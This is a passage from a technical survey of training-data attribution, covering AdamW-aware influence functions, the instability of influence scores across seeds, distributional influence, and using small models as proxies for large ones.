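An L2 penalty of strength λ adds λθ to the gradient. Adam's preconditioner divides this term by √v, so a parameter with √v of 0.01 shrinks 100 times as fast as an equally large one with √v of 1. AdamW uses "decoupled" weight decay, which keeps the decay out of the gradient and multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, so both parameters shrink at the same rate.

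The two methods also converge to different points. With an L2 penalty, training can stop where ∇R = −λθ, whichever optimiser it uses. With AdamW, the decay balances the rescaled gradient, so training settles roughly where ∇R = −λ(√v + e)θ. This resembles an L2 penalty that is stronger for parameters whose gradients are usually large.

AdamW and SGD can therefore reach different parameters with the same weight decay, even on a loss with one minimum. An influence formula for AdamW cannot simply add λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. Adding λ(√v + e) would come closer, but v depends on the training data, so removing an example also changes the strength of the decay.

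### Matching the formula to the optimiser

Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence to account for all of this. SGD-influence tracks how a removal changes the parameters. AdamW-influence also tracks how it changes m and v:

- dm ← β₁ dm + (1 − β₁) dg
- dv ← β₂ dv + 2(1 − β₂) g dg
- dθ ← (1 − ηλ) dθ − η [dm/(√v + e) − m dv/(2√v(√v + e)²)].

At the step that omits the example, dg is minus the example's share of the batch gradient. At later steps, dg is H dθ, because the changed parameters produce a different gradient. Tracking three quantities instead of one roughly triples the memory and computing time of the backward pass.

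They measured fidelity on four networks trained with AdamW. For each sampled training example, they repeated the run with that example removed from one step and everything else unchanged, including the starting parameters and the later batches. They computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on held-out examples. The table shows some of their results.

| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
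|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

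Within each row, the trained model and the true effects are the same for both formulas, so the columns differ only in how accurate the estimate is. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, using the formula for the right optimiser almost doubles the correlation, but for the CNN at 0.001, both correlations are below 0.1.

The reverse test supports the same explanation. When Deng and colleagues trained the CNN with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.808 and the AdamW formula 0.036. Each formula therefore works best for the optimiser it describes.

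The experiment's ground truth is the effect of leaving an example out of one training step, which is narrower than what ordinary leave-one-out retraining measures. The image networks and Llama were trained on each example once, so leaving it out of one step removes it from the run. GPT-2 was trained for three passes over its data, so the example was still used in the other two. In every case the result applies to one seed and batch order, so a formula could predict the effect in that run well without predicting the average effect over many runs.

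The comparison also covers only unrolled scores, so it does not show how much switching between SGD and AdamW would improve or worsen an ordinary influence function's estimates.

### Learning rate and run length

Comparing rows of the table is harder than comparing columns, because each learning rate produces a different model with different true effects. But the formulas predict those effects better at low learning rates. For the MLP, the correlation for AdamW-influence rises from 0.043 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.948 at 0.000001.

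The highest values come from networks that have barely trained. The image networks trained for only 78 steps (4,992 images in batches of 64). Adam moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 no weight can move by more than about 0.00008 in total. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over such a small distance. The result confirms the derivation but provides little evidence about networks that have learned their task.

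The GPT-2 results are more informative, since small learning rates are normal when continuing to train an existing language model. They also show that a longer run lowered the correlation for AdamW-influence much more when the learning rate was higher. Doubling the number of training sequences from 512 to 1,024, each 256 tokens long, doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327. At 0.00001, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

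The CNN trained with SGD is an exception to the trend with learning rate. The matching formula's correlation was highest, at 0.808, with a learning rate of 0.001, and was only about 0.61 at 0.00001 and 0.000001. The CNN's scores used a random subset of its parameters, which may limit the correlation they can reach once other errors are small.

Deng and colleagues also compared examples within the same batch of the MNIST runs. AdamW-influence ranked the examples almost perfectly for batches near the end of training, at all three learning rates they tested. It did worse for earlier batches, because the effect of removing an example then passes through more training steps. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that the difference between two runs can grow exponentially with further training.

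All of these runs are short. Llama was trained for only 64 steps, but its schedule takes 100 steps to raise the learning rate to its nominal value, so training never reached the rates in the table. The correlations may not hold over the many thousands of steps in full-scale pretraining, given the steep fall for GPT-2 between 48 and 96 steps.

### Estimating the error without retraining

For the MLP, Deng and colleagues split the error of the SGD formula into the optimiser mismatch that AdamW-influence corrects, the error in the estimated parameter change, and a small remainder. The error in the estimated parameter change makes up nearly all of the error that AdamW-influence leaves. The optimiser mismatch makes up a larger share of the total at low learning rates and near the end of training, because the linear estimate is otherwise accurate there.

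They then derived a way to estimate the remaining error from the original run. A linear estimate omits terms that depend on the square of the change. For parameter i at step t, the omitted part is roughly proportional to

ηₜ [ ‖dθ‖²/√vᵢ + (H dθ)ᵢ²/vᵢ ].

The first part of the error comes from the curvature changing as the parameters move, which happens with any optimiser. The second part comes from v, because Adam squares the gradients. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps gives the error proxy, which needs only one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

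The proxy ranked training examples well by their actual error. Across all 4,992 training images, its Spearman correlation with the size of the error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89 for the MLP and the CNN at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. Part of this correlation may arise because the proxy grows with the estimated size of the effect, and examples with large effects tend to have large errors. The test did not compare the proxy with a simpler predictor.

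The proxy also does not give the error in an influence score. A large parameter error may hardly affect a particular target, and a small one could reverse the sign of a score close to zero. The proxy is best used to flag examples whose scores need checking by retraining.

### How far ahead to predict

The same trade-off appears when a training procedure uses influence to select its own data. Deng and colleagues drew 64 candidate images at each step, estimated how much each would reduce a validation loss K steps later, and trained the MLP on the best 32. A larger K accounts for more of an image's eventual effect but gives errors more steps to build up.

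Among K values of 2, 5, 10 and 25, test error was lowest at K = 5 for a learning rate of 0.01, K = 10 for 0.001 and K = 25 for 0.0001. Since 25 was the largest value tried, the best K for a learning rate of 0.0001 may be higher.

Using the right optimiser helped here too. Llama was fine-tuned on the selected half of the candidates from a collection of instructions. Its perplexity on a question-answering test (lower is better) was 1.89 when the data was selected during training using AdamW-influence, and 2.03 using SGD-influence. With a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and 80% of the data kept, the figures were 1.859 and 1.872, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

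### Whether different optimisers value different data

An influence formula that assumes the wrong optimiser can misrank training examples even if the choice of optimiser has no effect on which examples matter. Showing that the examples' true effects differ between two optimisers requires retraining under both.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, compared the Shapley values of training examples under SGD and Adam. An example's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a model's performance when it joins subsets of the other examples. The researchers estimated these values by retraining on random subsets with each optimiser. The two sets of values had a Pearson correlation of only 0.058 and a Spearman correlation of 0.047.

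Ding and colleagues conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. This is plausible, but noise could also produce the low correlation. Even if the true values were identical, noise with about 16 times their variance in each set of estimates would reduce the correlation to 0.058. That is a lot of noise, but single examples have very small effects, so it is possible. The comparison does not include a repeat of the SGD calculation with a new seed, which would show how consistent the method's estimates are.

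They also test the accuracy of their scores, which they compute during a single run by multiplying the target gradient by each example's Adam update instead of its plain gradient. These scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with the measured effects, but each measurement covered only one Adam step, so the test leaves out errors that accumulate over a run. The paper gives correlations of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different places for scores that assume SGD, so it is unclear how much using Adam's update improves the correlation.

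They also trained DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and searched about 1,000 passages for the training passage that a given text paraphrased. The original ranked 6.6 on average with Adam-based scores and 150 with SGD-based scores. Plain keyword matching did better than either, with an average rank of 1.4. For texts that shared only the topic of the original, the average ranks were 69 for Adam, 233 for SGD and 328 for keyword matching.

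In a further test, they removed the lowest-scoring training examples from a set of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained DistilBERT, a small language model. With AdamW, removing the lowest 20% gave 87.2% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for removing a random 20%. With SGD, the figures were 82.3% and 77.1%. They used each optimiser's scores only to choose removals for that same optimiser. The test therefore shows that both sets of scores were useful, but not whether scores from SGD would have failed under AdamW.

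*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) studied data selection under five optimisers by training language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on the highest-scoring half of the candidates at each step. A candidate scored higher if its gradient, rescaled as the optimiser would rescale it, pointed in a direction that lowered the loss on a set of reasoning questions, and lower if it overlapped with candidates already chosen.

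Fan and colleagues argue from these formulas that the choice of optimiser should change which texts are selected. AdamW gives more weight to texts with large gradients for parameters whose gradients are usually small, such as those for rare features. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes its strength equal in all directions, so changes that would only alter those strengths have no effect. Counting how many of the same texts are selected with two optimisers would test the argument directly.

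Lion can hide differences between examples because it uses only the sign of each parameter's update, which depends mostly on a running average of past gradients. If that average is 1 and has a weight of 0.9, and the current gradient has a weight of 0.1, then gradients of 2 and −5 give totals of 1.1 and 0.4, and Lion takes the same step for both. An infinitesimal change in an example's weight almost never flips a sign, so an exactly unrolled score under Lion would be zero for every example, even though removing an example can flip some signs. An L1 penalty causes the same difficulty at its kink.

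With AdamW, selection lowered the loss on the reasoning tasks by 0.119 for the smaller model and 0.104 for the larger one. With Lion, the loss fell by 0.018 for the smaller model and rose by 0.004 for the larger one. The information lost by taking signs does not fully explain this difference, because the proof applies to Lion's exact rule and the experiments used a linear approximation of it. Each result comes from a single seed.

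Matching the score to the optimiser did not always give the best selection. When Fan and colleagues trained with a version of Muon, they selected more useful data with AdamW's scores or plain gradients than with Muon's own scores. This does not contradict the results for AdamW-influence, because Fan and colleagues measured how well the selected data trained a model, not how accurately the scores predicted the effect of each text. Their score for Muon was also a substitute that took less computation but does not reproduce how Muon actually responds to a change in the gradient.

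## Whether separately trained models share their influential examples

People often use influence scores from one model to make decisions about another. They may remove harmful examples before the next training run, or use a small model to find out which data most affect a large one. This works only if the examples rank similarly for both models, and accurately predicting the effects of retraining one model does not guarantee that. Basu and colleagues compared each network's scores with the results of retraining that same network, so even their best correlations do not show which examples would rank highly for another network.

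### How to compare two rankings

Top-k overlap is the share of one model's k most influential examples that are also in the other model's top k. Two unrelated rankings of n examples have an average overlap of k/n, so a 10% overlap between the top 10% of each ranking is no better than chance. Spearman correlation instead compares the full rankings, in which most examples usually have little influence.

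Two models' influence scores can be highly correlated even when their top examples differ. Suppose a dataset has two classes with 500 training images each. For one target, both models give scores close to +1 to every image of the target's class and close to −1 to the rest, but the order within each class is random. The Pearson correlation between the models' scores is nearly 1, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.75. But each model's top 100 is a random draw from the same 500 images, so the two lists share only about 20% of their images.

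Two models can also share many of their top examples when their scores are uncorrelated. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images have large scores in both models, but with random signs. Both correlations are then about zero, but the top tenths overlap by about 50%, because both come from the same 200 images.

### Changing only the seed

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish 0s from 1s. They repeated the experiment with about 800 images of the letters A and B from CoMNIST, another handwriting dataset. They varied the initial parameters, the order of the data and the batch size one at a time, then compared the scores from six pairs of models for each of 200 test images.

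The table shows how closely models with different initial parameters agree. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top 10%. Gradient cosine is the gradient product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions.

| Method | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 / 0.04 / 19% | 0.01 / 0.00 / 12% |
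| Influence function | 0.02 / 0.01 / 26% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 27% |
| TracIn | 0.78 / 0.83 / 56% | 0.79 / 0.94 / 63% |
| Gradient product | 0.78 / 0.66 / 59% | 0.62 / 0.91 / 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 / 0.87 / 55% | 0.96 / 0.82 / 35% |

Gradient cosine has the highest Pearson correlation on CoMNIST, but separately trained models share only about a third of its top examples. This resembles the two-class example above, so the cosine may mostly separate As from Bs. Influence functions show no correlation but an overlap well above chance. Perhaps the same images get large scores in every model, but the signs of those scores change between models. Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not test either explanation.

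When the models differed in data order instead of initial parameters, TracIn's overlap rose to 79% on MNIST and 70% on CoMNIST. The overlap for influence functions improved only slightly, to 33% and 32%, and the overlap for leave-one-out retraining did not improve. Changing the batch size also left the correlations for influence functions near zero.

The effects measured by leave-one-out retraining also agree poorly between runs, even though Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial parameters before and after each removal. The influence formula is therefore not the only source of instability. The classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, so removing one image usually changes the loss very little, and small differences between runs can easily hide the effect.

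The agreement between two seeds here is as low as the near-zero correlation that Ding and colleagues found between SGD and Adam, even though the optimiser did not change. This makes noise a more likely explanation for their result, although they measured Shapley values instead of single removals.

A second experiment showed that a method can give consistent results between seeds and still be inaccurate. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a trigger pattern to 100 training images of one class and gave them the other class's label. The network learned to misclassify images with the trigger, so a good method should identify the altered images as the cause of those errors. On MNIST, every method did so after averaging over 20 models, but on CoMNIST, only TracIn and gradient cosine did. The plain gradient product failed there, although its top examples were among the most consistent between seeds.

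### When an effect stands out from the noise

Some pairs of training and target examples could have a consistent effect even if average agreement is low. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, looked for such pairs by testing every pair in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten models with it and ten without it, and took the last five checkpoints of every run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it.

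For every pair, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the training image has no real effect. The table shows the p-values averaged over all pairs for a two-layer convolutional network.

| Data | What varied between runs | Retraining | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
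| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Changing the initial parameters added more noise than changing the batch order. On MNIST with fixed initial parameters, nearly every training image had a consistent effect on nearly every test image. With new initial parameters, most effects did not stand out from the noise. Gradient cosine again looked stable where the real effects were not, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

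The test used for retraining may overestimate the noise, which would make its p-values too high. The average p-value for CIFAR-10 is 0.692, but a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5 if no image had any effect. The test compares every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, and it treats differences between seeds as noise. But both groups start from the same ten sets of initial parameters, and much of that variation therefore cancels when the test averages the effects.

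Nguyen and colleagues also compared three types of network on MNIST, varying only the batch order. The average p-value for retraining was 0.025 with two convolutional layers, 0.370 with three and 0.786 for a vision transformer. They fine-tuned the transformer by training only small added matrices. This gave it about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network (597,514 against 620,362), so the number of trainable parameters cannot explain the gap between those two. Effects were less consistent between runs for some networks than for others, but the experiment did not test whether different networks share their influential examples.

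A few pairs had consistent effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs. Finding them without retraining is difficult. Influence scores varied most for roughly the same pairs as the retraining results did, but a pair can vary little in both simply because its score and its retraining effect are close to zero. The p-values from the two methods did not match well, so repeating the influence estimate on several models does not reliably show which pairs have consistent effects under retraining.

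In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) also treat influence as a statistical testing problem. They note that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next, and propose a method that accounts for this randomness using only a single run.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Another response is to predict the distribution of outputs over many runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, instead of the output of one model.

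The previous section's model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with point A (inputs (1, 0), target 1) and point B (inputs (1, 2), target 5), shows how an example can change this distribution without changing its average. Suppose each run of gradient descent starts from random parameters s₁ and s₂ with mean 0 and variance 1. With both points in the data, every run ends at (1, 2) and predicts exactly 1 for A. Without A, each run stops at the nearest parameters that fit B, and its prediction for A is

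1 + 0.8s₁ − 0.4s₂.

The predictions still average 1, but their variance across runs has risen from 0 to 0.8. A therefore has no influence on the average prediction, even though it makes the runs agree. It does influence the average loss, which rises from 0 to 0.4 because squared error penalises deviations in both directions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared three measures of change in the distribution of outputs: the shift in the mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. They retrained networks on 20 random subsets, each missing 10% of the data, and ranked the subsets by each measure. They used MNIST and Concrete, a regression dataset for predicting the strength of concrete.

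The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance were similar, differing by an average of about one and a half places per subset. Even so, their top 10%, which is two of the 20 subsets, overlapped by 47% on Concrete and 54% on MNIST, or about one subset on average. The top two by mean and by variance overlapped by 8% and 11%, about what chance would produce.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to pick MNIST images whose removal would make a prediction vary less between training runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction. But when they ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on this variance, only full unrolling did well. Finding a few images with a strong effect may be easier than ranking subsets whose effects are similar.

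Unlike the usual LDS, the rankings by Wasserstein distance and variance also depend on the overall scale of the scores, because if all the scores are too small, the predicted distribution moves too little. EK-FAC often gets this scale wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct it with a single factor, chosen so that multiplying a gradient by the Hessian and then by EK-FAC's inverse returns roughly the original gradient. The correction needs no retraining and slightly improved both rankings.

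This approach gives a different explanation for poor results in leave-one-out tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted the output of a network trained on the Concrete dataset for one test example after removing each of several training examples individually. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual retrained models but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. The effects of removal were predictable, but much smaller than the variation between runs.

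The test used one small dataset, one target and full unrolling, so influence functions might do worse. Still, it shows that results from ten or twenty runs can be misleading. If the noise has 100 times the variance of the stable effects, the averages of two separate sets of 20 runs have a correlation of only 0.17. A correlation of 0.9 requires 900 runs in each set.

### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

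For a quadratic loss, the previous section showed that the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function as training continues. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this for losses that need not be convex and can have many minima. The proof applies to stochastic gradient descent under these conditions:

- Each step draws its batch independently at random.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate proportional to 1/t at step t qualifies, and a constant rate does not.
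- The Hessian and the gradient of the removed example z are bounded and do not change abruptly. The parameters and the unrolled derivative also stay bounded during training.
- The run approaches local minima, not a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction.
- At these minima, the gradient of z has no component along directions with zero curvature.
- All other curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value.
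- Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, started near the minima, converges uniformly and fast enough that its distance from its endpoint has a bounded total over time.

As the number of steps T grows, the unrolled derivative −d_T then approaches

H⁺∇L(z, θ) + a component along the flat directions,

where θ is a minimum that the run approaches. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which divides by every nonzero curvature and gives flat directions no weight. The first term is the influence function without damping. Different runs can approach different minima, each with its own gradients and curvature, so the theorem allows the same training example to have different scores in different runs. To approximate the distribution of models trained without z, one can train many models on the full data and shift each one's parameters by its own H⁺∇L(z, θ)/n.

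The influence function omits the component along flat directions, which depends on the training path and may never converge. This omission made little difference on the Concrete dataset because the target gradients lay almost entirely outside those directions. The correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

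The theorem covers infinitesimal changes in an example's weight, not its complete removal. In the example with A and B, giving A slightly less weight still leaves (1, 2) as the only minimum, so the influence function and the limit of unrolling are both zero. But removing A completely raises the variance of the prediction from 0 to 0.8.

A second derivation replaces the training run with the assumption that the probability of ending at parameters θ is proportional to e^(−βR(θ)), so low-loss parameters are more likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima, and shifting each model by its influence function is then the best small correction for a change in the weight of z. This result requires, among other conditions, that the loss on z be the same at every global minimum. That condition holds for networks that fit every example perfectly, but with squared error the gradient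 of the loss on z is then zero, so the formula predicts no change.

### What averaging over models buys and costs

Averaging scores over several trained models cancels some of the noise from the seed. If c is again the ratio of noise variance to stable variance in the scores, two averages over E models each should correlate at about 1/(1 + c/E). When c is 1, the correlation is 0.5 between single models, 0.83 between averages over five models, and 0.95 between averages over twenty, so most of the gain comes from the first few models.

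Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested whether separately trained models share influential examples by comparing influence estimates averaged over two separate sets of 20 models, which differed in both initial parameters and data order. The table shows the overlap between the top 10% of examples from each set.

| Method | MNIST, single | MNIST, average of 20 | CoMNIST, single | CoMNIST, average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
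| Leave-one-out retraining | 17% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence function | 29% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| TracIn | 62% | 82% | 61% | 83% |
| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% | 35% | 62% |

Averaging scores over 20 models helped TracIn and gradient cosine a lot but barely helped influence functions. The reason may be that Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian with damping. If negative curvature nearly cancels the damping in one model, that model's scores can become enormous and dominate the average. They found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot, which fits this explanation.

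If so, the result is more about inverting a Hessian with negative eigenvalues than about influence functions in general. Averaging did help ASTRA, which uses the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. Averaging ranks rather than raw scores would also limit the effect of a single extreme model.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Twenty models require twenty training runs, and each model needs its own gradient and curvature calculations. Leave-one-out retraining multiplies the number of training runs by the number of examples to remove. Dropout masks can replace some of these runs, as described earlier, but they do not reproduce all the differences between seeds.

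A score averaged across models estimates how an example affects models trained in a certain way, which is useful for deciding what data to use next. Someone investigating an error in one deployed model needs to know which examples affected that model, and the average may be a poor estimate of their effects on it.

### Small models as guides to large ones

Influence takes far less computation to estimate for a small model, so researchers often use one as a proxy for a larger model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) began by testing such proxies without influence scores. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods chose the other four. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss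 also gave the largest model a low loss.

Separately trained models generally shared their influential examples. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much computation to train. On some tasks the correlation was high even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses, because the loss can respond to the data when accuracy does not.

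The losses of the smallest model, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation, did not correlate well with the largest model's on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. When individual test examples were compared, the models agreed on the great majority in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but on fewer in SQuAD.

These results concern large changes in the training data. Swapping Wikipedia for another source can affect models of every size in similar ways even if those models depend on different individual passages. Each correlation is also based on only ten training sets.

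Khaddaj and colleagues then tested attribution scores directly, using TRAK on ResNets of different widths. They computed scores from each small network and measured how well those scores predicted the largest network's outputs after it was retrained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, this measure, the LDS, was 0.21 with the largest network's own scores and at least 0.19 with scores from every smaller network, including one a thousandth of the size. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the scores came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

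Small networks were therefore nearly as useful as the large one for this prediction. But because the LDS values are so low, their similarity does not show that the networks rank the same examples highly. Two sets of predictions can each have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and no correlation with each other. Khaddaj and colleagues do report that the most helpful and most harmful images for a target generally overlapped across network sizes. Because the LDS is low, a better attribution method could also reveal differences between sizes that TRAK misses.

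Separately trained language models may agree more on which kinds of text are influential than on which individual passages are. For SQuAD, samples of the most helpful training texts include quizzes or question-and-answer pages at 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. This broad agreement may be enough for choosing training data. When Khaddaj and colleagues used each model's scores to select data for the 760-million-parameter model, every selection worked much better than random data. However, the benefit began to shrink once the smaller model used to compute the scores had about a quarter of the large model's training computation. Selecting individual passages therefore seems to need models closer in size than comparing whole data sources does.

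*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which covers models with up to 52 billion parameters, reports that influence patterns become more abstract as models grow. If a large model's most influential passages share an idea with the target, while a small model's mostly share its wording, the small model's top list could miss the passages that most influence the large model. The abstraction has limits, since influence fell to nearly zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

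This is compatible with the results of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose largest language model was almost 70 times smaller and whose tests mostly used average losses. But it means agreement between models with fewer than a billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger ones. Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for a model with 52 billion parameters, so it is hard to check how much of the shift towards abstraction comes from the examples' true influence and how much from the estimates.
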